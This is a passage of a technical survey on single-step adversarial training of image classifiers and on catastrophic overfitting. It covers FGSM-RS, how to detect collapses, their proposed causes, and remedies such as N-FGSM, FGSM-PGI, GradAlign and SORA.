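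Their set-up may have contributed to this, because they kept the version of each model with the lowest adversarial loss on validation data. If that loss came from the training attack, the rule would favour models with masked gradients. Even so, anyone who trains on FGSM-RS should also test with a gradient-free attack. Schwinn and colleagues call FGSM-RS "RFGSM", the name that Torchattacks uses for R+FGSM.

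### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues think that training examples need to span the whole box of allowed perturbations. FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, and R+FGSM with random and gradient steps of equal size moves each one by ε or not at all. A network trained on these examples could learn to be robust only at those values.

They support this by looking at where PGD finds adversarial examples. PGD pushes most pixels close to the edge of the box when the model is robust, but leaves more of them between the centre and the edge, where FGSM examples never lie, when the model has collapsed. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) repeats the argument, pointing out that the sign function in R+FGSM stops the random start from reaching most of the box.

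Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network only on corners of the box. They ran ten-step PGD on each training image, then set each pixel's perturbation to +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, which suggests that examples from the interior aren't essential. They conclude that what matters is finding a corner where the loss is high, and that FGSM fails because a single step often doesn't find one.

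#### The effect on the perturbation's length

Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Lemma 1 of their paper gives a bound on its expected Euclidean length, for an image with d colour values and a gradient step α between 0 and 2ε:

E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

The expression under the second root is the average squared change of one pixel. To derive it, take a pixel with a positive gradient. Its position before clipping is equally likely to be anywhere from α − ε to α + ε. The part of this range above ε has length α, and the clip moves all of it to ε. The average squared change is therefore

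(1/2ε) · [ αε² + ∫ x² dx from α − ε to ε ]

which works out to the expression in the lemma. A negative gradient gives the same result.

At α = 1.25ε, the terms sum to 0.333ε² + 0.781ε² − 0.326ε² = 0.789ε². The square root is 0.888ε, or about 7.1/255 per pixel for ε = 8/255, compared with 8/255 for FGSM. At α = 2ε, the formula gives ε, so the perturbation is no shorter than FGSM's. This fits the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at that step size.

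The derivation assumes that the sign of a pixel's gradient doesn't depend on its random start. This is nearly true if the loss is close to linear, but can fail when the loss is strongly curved. If each pixel's gradient always had the same sign as its start, any gradient step of ε or more would take every pixel to the edge, and the random start wouldn't shorten the perturbation. The lemma is therefore best read as a description of training before the collapse.

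A shorter perturbation helps because FGSM relies on a linear approximation, whose error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length. Reducing the typical change per pixel from 8/255 to 7.1/255 lowers the squared length by 21%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed on trained networks that the approximation improves as the length falls, even if the largest change to any pixel stays at ε.

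If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM-RS. They trained networks in both ways on CIFAR-10, stopping early to avoid any collapse, and tested them at ε = 8/255:

| Training attack | Gradient step | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM-RS | 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Replacing the random start with a step one pixel level shorter gave almost exactly the same robustness, which is strong evidence that randomness isn't necessary at this budget.

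#### Objections to the length explanation

The experiment with corners doesn't fully refute Wong and colleagues. It shows that a network can do without interior examples when the attack uses ten gradient steps to choose the corner. A single-step attack chooses much less carefully, and variety in the examples might still help to make up for that.

Perturbation length also does not easily explain the MNIST experiment with different starts. If the gradient signs are independent of the start, and clipping at black and white makes no difference, the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.24 for both attacks with a gradient step of 0.30. Yet robust accuracy averaged 26.53% with starts of ±0.15 and 86.21% with uniform starts. R+FGSM has a shorter perturbation than FGSM-RS, at 0.21 per pixel, and still failed in many runs. Some property of the uniform start other than length must have mattered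 in this experiment.

*Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020) offers another explanation. Training with random starts amounts to attacking a smoothed loss, which averages the original loss over many small random changes to the image. Averaging removes narrow bumps, so a long gradient step is more likely to increase the loss.

The one-dimensional loss used earlier, 1 + δ − 0.6·tanh(5δ), shows the effect. Its slope at the clean input is −2, which points the wrong way, but its average slope over uniform starts between −1 and 1 is +0.4. The paper also argues that plain FGSM's success with a shorter step fits this account, because a short step depends less on the loss being smooth. The result with the 7/255 step is therefore compatible with both explanations.

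N-FGSM, a later method, is more direct evidence against the length explanation. It draws its noise from a wider range than FGSM-RS and doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget, so its perturbations are longer. Under the length explanation it should collapse sooner, but it is more stable. *SORA* attributes this to the greater variety of N-FGSM's perturbations, including their sizes. Wong and colleagues had proposed a similar idea six years earlier.

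Shorter perturbations seem to explain most of the benefit of FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the evidence is most direct. They don't explain the MNIST results or N-FGSM, so they are probably not the only reason random starts help.

### Where FGSM-RS stops working

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists FGSM-RS among the first methods to reduce catastrophic overfitting, but FGSM-RS still fails at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 models at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with the recommended step size of 1.25ε. Plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255. At 10/255, FGSM-RS models had 0% robust accuracy.

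Early stopping helps at larger budgets, but FGSM-RS still falls well short of PGD-10 training. At ε = 16/255, FGSM-RS with early stopping reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training with early stopping. Free training also collapsed to 0% at this budget. PGD-2 training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a second gradient step delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

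The limit also depends on the data. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, FGSM-RS already had 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, where PGD-2 reached 47.28% and PGD-10 reached 52.08%. The collapsed models had 95.38% clean accuracy, the highest of any adversarially trained model in that comparison. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three passes and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. Each ImageNet result comes from a single run, but together they show that we can't assume a random start makes training safer.

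Settings that work on one dataset need to be checked again on another, even at the same ε. With the standard CIFAR-10 settings, raising ε from 8/255 to 10/255, or the gradient step from 10/255 to 12/255, is enough to remove all robustness. Wong and colleagues found that running five-step PGD on a single training batch after each pass through the training data was enough to detect this loss.

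## Catastrophic overfitting: how to detect it and what causes it

In catastrophic overfitting, a model that has become fairly robust through single-step adversarial training loses nearly all of that robustness within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). Meanwhile, the model makes fewer errors on the training attack, so it appears to improve if the training log records only that attack.

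Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse in detail. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and measured it on test images. Around epoch 23, the results changed like this:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. FGSM's single step had been finding perturbations almost as harmful as PGD's, but it no longer did so after that point.

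*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting, for any training attack, as a sudden rise in accuracy under that attack together with a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger one. Both changes appear on test images as well as training images, so the model has overfitted to the attack rather than to its training images. Robust overfitting is a separate, more gradual problem, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion still saw slight signs of it in runs where they had prevented catastrophic overfitting.

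Detecting collapses in a training log requires thresholds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan counts a collapse if accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. This rule suits CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 but misses collapses at larger budgets. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao and colleagues trained a network with FGSM-RS at ε = 16/255 that reached at most 26.01% accuracy under ten-step PGD before falling to zero, so a 30-point drop was impossible. A relative rule avoids this problem, for example by counting a collapse when PGD accuracy falls by two thirds from its best value so far.

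### Gradient alignment

The last row of the table compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ), with η uniform in the box

The alignment is 1 if the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the box, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation. It is close to 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. Measuring the alignment takes two gradients per image, and their lengths don't affect the result.

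A model can have high alignment without being robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 on an untrained network with random weights. They also proved that alignment in a one-layer convolutional network with random weights can't fall below 0.5 as the number of filters and image patches grows. Training therefore starts in a state where FGSM works, which helps explain why the collapse comes later.

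A sudden drop in alignment is the warning sign of a collapse. Low alignment alone doesn't prove one. In FGSM training on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually and the models stayed robust.

### How one filter can break FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced catastrophic overfitting in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. A filter computes the same weighted sum on every small patch of the image. When they trained the network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255, its PGD accuracy and gradient alignment fell together, as in the larger network.

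One of the four filters had turned into a version of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. Its weights, and the weights on its output, had grown far larger than those of the other filters. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

A Laplace filter outputs almost nothing on smooth parts of an image, so a little random noise can dominate its output. The network then passes on positive outputs and replaces negative ones with zero, and only patches with a positive output contribute to the gradient. For a network with a single filter, the alignment is

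Σ uᵢ²aᵢbᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ²aᵢ · Σ uᵢ²bᵢ )

where uᵢ is the weight on patch i, aᵢ is 1 if the patch is active in the clean image and 0 if not, and bᵢ is the same for the noisy image. Suppose there are 1,000 patches with equal weights. The clean image activates 10 of them, and the noisy image activates 500, including 5 of the original 10. The alignment is then 5/√(10 × 500) = 0.07. For an ordinary filter with 500 active patches before the noise, 490 after it and 480 in common, it would be 0.97.

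In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible for catastrophic overfitting. Pan's results also suggest that the damage is spread out. He identified the fifth of a collapsed network's weight tensors that had changed most and reset them to their values from before the collapse. This raised accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network.

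Those large changes were mostly in the later layers, whereas *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that earlier layers distort sooner and more severely. Both findings can be true, because a small change to an early layer affects everything computed after it.

### Monitoring a training run

A basic monitoring procedure needs only a PGD attack and some disk space:

1. Set aside about 1,000 training images and never train on them.
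2. After each epoch, switch the model to evaluation mode and attack these images with FGSM and with PGD, using at least ten steps and the training ε.
3. Save the model's weights together with both accuracies.
4. Investigate if PGD accuracy falls well below its best value while FGSM accuracy holds steady or rises.
5. If the model has collapsed, go back to a checkpoint from before the fall and test it with PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack.

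Ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images takes 10,000 gradient computations. An epoch of single-step training on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 98,000, two per image, so running this check after every epoch adds about 10%. At an accuracy of 45%, the standard error on 1,000 images is 1.6 points, which is small enough to recognise a collapse.

Pan found that over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy under ten-step PGD never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below. A threshold of 8 points therefore separates collapses from normal dips, but the healthy runs all used Pan's own training method, so other methods need their own baseline.

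The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is harder to use alone. It was only 3.4 points just before the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, while Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs. A growing gap is stronger evidence of catastrophic overfitting if PGD accuracy is falling at the same time.

One check per epoch can also be too infrequent. In one of Pan's runs, the steep part of the collapse lasted only 75 batches. Frequent checks needn't take much more computation than one large check per epoch. Running ten-step PGD on one held-out batch after every 50 training batches adds 10 gradient passes to the 100 that training uses.

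Some signals take even less computation to track. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. FGSM training already computes the loss before and after the attack, so counting these examples adds almost no work. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracked how much the attack raised the loss during single-step training on MNIST. This measure rose at first, then quickly decayed.

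Another way to detect catastrophic overfitting is to measure the distance between a model's logits on FGSM and PGD examples. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), this distance stayed stable throughout training on seven-step PGD but grew rapidly when FGSM-trained models collapsed. The rapid growth confirms a collapse but gives no clear advance warning.

#### Is there any advance warning?

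Pan's best candidate is the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's. This cosine, measured every 50 batches, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. The same pattern appeared with three random seeds.

The warning may be shorter than this suggests. Pan smoothed the curves, which can spread a sharp fall over the batches around it. In a separate record with a checkpoint every 100 batches, the cosine fell from 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint to 0.00 at the next, where PGD accuracy had already fallen from 44% to 11%.

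The warning did not appear in measurements taken once per epoch. In published training logs, statistics meant to detect growing instability gave an alarm before only 3 of 11 collapses.

In one of Pan's runs, 16% of the images that were robust at first became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct class tended to have only a small lead on these images, but tracking images by the size of that lead didn't give an earlier alarm.

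### Weak attacks can hide the collapse

An attack used to monitor training can fail for the same reason as the training attack. Pan also tested collapsed models with three PGD steps of 2/255. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the model, so anyone monitoring with the three-step attack would have wrongly concluded that robustness was improving. R+FGSM is no safer for monitoring, since it failed to reveal the weakness of the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

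Even ordinary PGD can miss a collapse. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues added an artificial pattern to images from 100 ImageNet classes and trained models on them with FGSM. For some of the collapsed models, PGD found no adversarial perturbations but AutoAttack did. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues think the curvature that makes FGSM fail had become strong enough to make PGD fail too.

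Two of Pan's collapsed models on CIFAR-10 looked healthy by their accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, ten-step PGD | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD | 0.055 | 0.854 |
| Test accuracy, AutoAttack | 7.5% | 7.6% |

The cosine detects catastrophic overfitting in the first model but not in the second. Pan concludes that the second model had memorised the held-out images, although it never trained on them. His evidence is that accuracy was much lower on test images, at 25.6%, but the attack on those images used 50 PGD steps instead of ten. The ten-step attack on the held-out images may have stalled. Running both attacks on both sets of images would show which explanation is right.

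One other clue was the second model's clean accuracy, which was 92.6%, compared with 79% to 81% for healthy models trained in the same way. A sudden rise in clean accuracy is therefore a reason to run a stronger attack. The lack of a rise doesn't rule out collapse, because other collapsed models have had ordinary clean accuracy.

### Early stopping

The simplest response to a collapse is to stop training and keep the last robust checkpoint. That model has lower clean accuracy, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, because it hasn't finished training.

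A model can become robust again after its first collapse. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM-RS for 200 epochs. It collapsed at epoch 22, was robust again from epoch 45, and collapsed for good soon after epoch 70. Stopping at the first collapse would have missed more than 25 later epochs in which the model was robust. A team with enough computing time can let the run continue, then use a strong attack to choose among the saved checkpoints.

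It also helps to save a running average of the weights. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, Pan found that the averaged model collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and not at all in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged model eventually collapsed in all nine runs he could check. Before testing an averaged model, the tester has to recompute its batch normalisation statistics on training images. Without this step, Pan's averaged models did no better than chance.

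### The loss stops being linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that catastrophic overfitting happens because the loss stops being close to linear inside the box, so the gradient at the starting point no longer leads FGSM to adversarial examples. The fall in alignment and the network with four filters both support this explanation.

In one set of experiments, FGSM training with GradAlign, a penalty on low gradient alignment, didn't collapse even at ε = 32/255. This suggests that a loss of linearity is a necessary step in the collapse. However, all three of Zhao and colleagues' GradAlign runs collapsed at ε = 16/255, and it isn't clear whether the penalty was strong enough to keep the alignment high.

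This explanation does not account for why the network becomes less linear, or why the change is so sudden. *ZeroGrad* (2021) raises the second problem and points to very small entries in the input gradient as a possible cause. FGSM moves a pixel by the full ε however small its gradient is. If a weight update changes an entry from +0.0001 to −0.0001, that pixel's perturbation changes from +ε to −ε. If many entries change sign in this way, the training examples could change abruptly from one update to the next.

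*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) seems to attribute catastrophic overfitting to the opposite, large gradients. It grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size and trained a model on each group with FGSM-RS. As the step size increased, models trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. The two findings are compatible, since a gradient can be large overall and still have many entries close to zero.

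### Errors between the image and the end of the step

FGSM training uses only full-length perturbations. Kim and colleagues argue that a model can learn to classify images correctly after a full step while misclassifying them after a shorter one. To measure this, they took the images that a model classifies correctly both unperturbed and after a full FGSM step, and tried 100 shorter steps in the same direction. Their distortion measure is the share of these images that the model misclassifies after at least one shorter step.

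In the FGSM-RS run, distortion appeared when robustness to seven-step PGD collapsed, disappeared when robustness recovered, and returned with the final collapse. Models trained on two-step PGD and on TRADES never showed distortion. After the collapse, PGD needed smaller perturbations to fool the model, which is consistent with the model making errors close to the image. Choosing the step length separately for each image prevented the collapse.

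Distortion is one way the loss can be nonlinear. If the loss rose steadily along the FGSM direction, a shorter step would rarely fool a model that withstands the full one.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found a collapse without this distortion. They trained a model on one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the input only that far. After the collapse, the attack failed because its perturbations had become too short. Larger perturbations in the attack's direction still did more harm than smaller ones, and no new boundary had appeared.

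A steeper gradient at the clean image could produce this result, because DeepFool divides the model's lead for the correct class by the size of the gradient. Since DeepFool's step length varies, a fixed step length can't be the cause of every collapse. A fixed step also isn't enough to cause a collapse, since FGSM training with one works at small budgets. In both the FGSM and DeepFool collapses, the model changed in a way that made its own training attack ineffective.

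### Easy features that aren't robust

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to find out why the network becomes nonlinear by changing the data. A feature here is any pattern that helps to predict the class, and it is non-robust if a small perturbation can make it misleading. They gave each class its own pattern v(y), with every entry equal to +1 or −1, and added it to the images:

x̃ = x + β·v(y)

They then trained networks with FGSM for several values of β and ε. At ε = 4/255 and 6/255, the original CIFAR-10 images cause no collapse. The modified images gave three different results:

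- If β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and was about as robust as before.
- If β was much larger than ε, the network relied on the pattern and was robust, because the attack couldn't remove it.
- If β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

At β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, for example, an attacker can weaken the pattern to a quarter of its strength but can't remove it. The pattern is enough to classify clean images perfectly, but the network also needs the original image content to classify robustly.

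Tests on images with the right pattern, with no pattern and with another class's pattern showed which information the networks used. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the image content. A network trained without attacks used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then used only the pattern.

They also measured the curvature of the loss, using the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Curvature rose steeply at first in both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but grew to 100 times the PGD value under FGSM. They argue that the network needs curvature to combine the two kinds of features, and that the extra curvature makes FGSM ineffective, so training no longer requires the network to use the harder features.

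A control experiment strengthens this argument. It removed from each image any component that overlapped with the added patterns, so that the network no longer had to separate the two. Curvature then stayed low, and none of the settings tried before caused a collapse. The step length, attack and network were the same, so the data must have made the difference.

Whether natural images cause collapses in the same way is less certain. The curvature follows a similar course on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and removing fine detail from the images prevents the collapse at that budget:

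| FGSM training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255, original images | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| ε = 8/255, fine detail removed | 81.1% | 47.0% |
| ε = 16/255, original images | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| ε = 16/255, fine detail removed | 78.6% | 0.0% |

The result at 8/255 fits the earlier finding about the Laplace filter, which responds to fine detail, but the result at 16/255 shows that fine detail can't be the only cause. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call features the most likely cause of catastrophic overfitting in general, but their experiments prove only that features can cause it. They produced the effect on several datasets, including SVHN and 100 ImageNet classes, and with a larger network.

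*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that collapsed models had almost completely stopped using features that several classes share. This fits the idea that networks drop useful features when they collapse, but this loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

### A hidden trigger

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the model learns to associate it with a class. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation could serve as a trigger that reveals the class. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016.

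To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty when an image's perturbation resembled the average perturbation for its class. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD at the end of FGSM-RS training was 21.00% with the penalty and 0% without it. The penalty prevented the collapse for two networks, two datasets and two training methods.

They take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but a penalty can prevent a collapse for other reasons, such as by making the loss smoother. The published formula also can't be exactly what they used, because it applies the penalty to the sign of the gradient. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty would have no effect on the weights.

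Other results in the same paper fit the trigger explanation poorly. If the perturbations revealed the class, they should differ clearly between classes after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations from different classes formed distinct groups in the healthy model but overlapped completely in the collapsed one. They interpret the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway in the network now produces the gradients and that the perturbations retain only a weak trigger.

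Their accuracy figures raise a similar problem. All eight collapsed models in their main comparison classified images with the attack's starting perturbation more accurately than FGSM images. For one CIFAR-100 model, accuracy was 39.40% on clean images, 52.36% with the starting perturbation and 47.41% under FGSM. The starting perturbation raised accuracy more than FGSM did, so the gain under FGSM can't be because FGSM revealed the class. That explanation may suit plain FGSM better. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network also had higher accuracy under attack, and plain FGSM has no random start that could account for it.

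### Weight drift

Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and kept a running average of its weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates. Under ten-step PGD, the averaged model's accuracy stayed at 44% to 46% while the accuracy of the model with the current weights collapsed.

Pan then tested points along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. On the paths to collapsed weights, robustness to ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

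The 7.5% change in training loss may be larger than it seems. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the correct class's target probability to about 0.64 instead of 1. With ten classes, the smoothed loss can't fall below about 1.44, and a model that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included the smoothing, 7.5% of a typical value of 1.9 is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range from 1.44 to 2.30.

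The flat path also explains only why training doesn't reverse the collapse, not what starts it. Pan suggests that random noise in the updates moves the weights, but the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 with all three seeds, which looks more like a consistent push. He also says that the drift has a persistent direction in plain FGSM training, the method he used for these measurements.

This evidence needs independent replication because it comes from a single-author preprint, and the measurements of the path cover only one type of network on 32 × 32 pixel images.

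### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. Interacting features may make the network more curved, which then makes FGSM ineffective. With a fixed step, the curvature can appear as misclassified points between the image and the end of the step. A flat training loss would explain why the network doesn't recover. Together, the explanations could describe how training reaches the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues identified in 2017.

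Loss of linearity is the best-supported immediate cause of catastrophic overfitting, because it appears in every study that measured it and preventing it usually prevents the collapse. The feature explanation is the best-supported account of the earlier cause, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues both caused and prevented a collapse by changing only the data.

The trigger explanation is the hardest to combine with the others. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations no longer matched the class patterns after the collapse, even though the network relied entirely on those patterns. One could test the trigger explanation directly by adding one image's FGSM perturbation to an image from another class. The model should often predict the first image's class if the perturbation acts as a trigger, but not if FGSM merely fails to find a strong attack because the loss is curved.

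Pan's explanation and the feature explanation also differ on whether the collapse improves the training loss. It should if the network is taking a shortcut, and the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run suggests that it does. But Pan found no improvement in the training loss at the collapsed weights. Repeating his measurement without label smoothing would help settle the question.

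## Choosing a method that prevents catastrophic overfitting

Researchers have published many variants of single-step training meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Each changes one or two parts of the procedure: the noise added before the gradient step, the starting point, the loss, the step size, or the weights. Most take a quarter to half as long as PGD training, but several still suffer catastrophic overfitting on some datasets or networks.

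### Changing the noise

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed N-FGSM, which adds more noise than FGSM-RS and doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget. The CIFAR-10 training command that de Jorge and colleagues published with their code corresponds to

x′ = x + η, with each entry of η uniform between −2ε and 2ε

x_adv = x′ + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

Clipping would undo much of the attack at this noise level. A pixel with noise of +2ε moves to +3ε or +ε, depending on its gradient, and clipping would put it at +ε either way. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, so the noisy image becomes the training image and the attack starts from there.

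N-FGSM pushes about half of the pixels outside the budget, by as much as 2ε. If the gradient signs don't depend on the noise, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for FGSM-RS. The larger perturbations seem to lower clean accuracy. When *SORA* compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM had 79.05% clean accuracy and 43.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM-RS had 82.61% and 42.48%.

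N-FGSM computes two gradients per update, the same as FGSM-RS. De Jorge and colleagues report that it matches or beats GradAlign, which changes the loss, while training three times as fast. They also found that a larger ε needs a wider noise range.

### Changing the starting point

Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM from a start that is already adversarial. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for such a start that needs no extra gradient. Their method, FGSM-PGI, reuses old perturbations. One version takes them from the previous batch, and another stores one for every training image and reuses it in the next epoch. The version they recommend also keeps a running total m of past gradient signs for each image:

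c = sign(∇L(θ, x + η, y))

δ = clip(η + α·c), the perturbation used for training

m ← μ·m + c, then η ← clip(η + α·sign(m)), the start for the next epoch

With their setting of μ = 0.3, the running total should make no difference, because past signs can contribute at most 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43 to m, too little to outweigh the current sign of ±1. By the published formulas, the recommended version therefore produces the same perturbations as the simpler one that stores them for one epoch, unless a gradient entry is exactly zero. The small difference between the two versions' results must come from random variation or from code that departs from the formulas.

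FGSM-PGI also adds a loss term, λ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖₂² with λ = 10, which penalises a change in the model's output between the start and the end of the step. Jia and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with and without this term. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the best checkpoint, then the last:

| Starting point | Without the term | With the term |
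|---|---|---|
| Random (FGSM-RS) | 37.07% → 0.00% | 46.80% → 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% → 42.08% | 47.47% → 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% → 42.84% | 47.94% → 46.83% |
| Running total | 43.99% → 43.26% | 49.00% → 49.00% |

The new start and the extra term were each enough to prevent the collapse. The term contributed more to robustness, and it accounts for the entire increase in training time, from 51 to 73 minutes. PGD training took 265 minutes and reached 48.68%.

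Jia and colleagues also give a proof that their perturbations are much shorter than those of FGSM-RS. The proof assumes that the gradient step has a Euclidean length of at most ε. A sign step of ε on a CIFAR-10 image is about 55ε long before clipping, so the proof doesn't apply to the method they ran.

The main drawback is memory. Storing one 32-bit perturbation for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 0.6 GB, and storing one for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million images at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 770 GB. Jia and colleagues therefore used only the previous-batch version on ImageNet.

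### Changing the loss

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the loss of gradient alignment that accompanies a collapse:

loss = L(θ, x_FGSM, y) + λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is random noise within the budget. Lowering the penalty requires computing how each input gradient changes with the weights, which is a second derivative of the loss. Training gets this by backpropagating through an earlier backward pass. This makes GradAlign about three times as slow as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, and on larger images it can be slower than PGD.

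Penalties on the model's outputs avoid second derivatives. NuAT puts the differences between the clean and adversarial logits of a whole batch into one matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Suppose a batch has two images and the attack changes one logit of each by 1. The nuclear norm is 1.41 if the same logit changes in both images, and 2 if different logits change. The penalty therefore favours changes that the images share. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes the opposite effect, a penalty on concentrating the changes in a few directions.

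You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the adversarial loss with an upper bound. Write d for the change in the logits, f(x + δ) − f(x). The cross-entropy loss is convex in the logits, and its curvature there is at most 1/2, so

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + d · ∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖d‖₂²

This gradient is taken with respect to the logits and equals the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class. If a two-class model has logits of (2, 0) on the clean image and (0, 0) after the attack, and the first class is correct, the bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 1 = 1.37, while the actual loss is 0.69. Training on the bound pushes the model harder to keep its logits stable. You and Lee gradually shift the weight back to the ordinary loss during training.

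Adding the bound to existing fast methods reportedly improves robustness. But the bound limits the loss only at the perturbation that the training attack found. If that attack has stopped finding harmful perturbations, the bound does not limit the loss at the worst one in the box.

### Changing the step

Adaptive methods shorten the gradient step when the loss is strongly curved. SORA estimates the curvature from two gradients that training computes anyway: g at the random start, and g′ at the end of the step, which the backward pass for the weight update can also return. With p = sign(g), the share of the original slope that remains at the end of the step is

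v = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the loss is quadratic along the step, the slope falls at a constant rate. Suppose a step of 4 pixel levels leaves half the slope. The slope would then reach zero, and the loss its maximum, after 8 levels. In general the best step is the step taken divided by 1 − v. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant:

α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)), or 2ε if v ≥ 1

SORA averages v over recent batches and uses the average to set α*, the longest step allowed, for the next batch. It then moves each colour value by a step of random size between 0 and α*, and doesn't clip the result to the budget. At ε = 8/255, α* stays at its limit of 16/255 until v falls below about 0.68. At v = 0.2, α* is 6.4/255.

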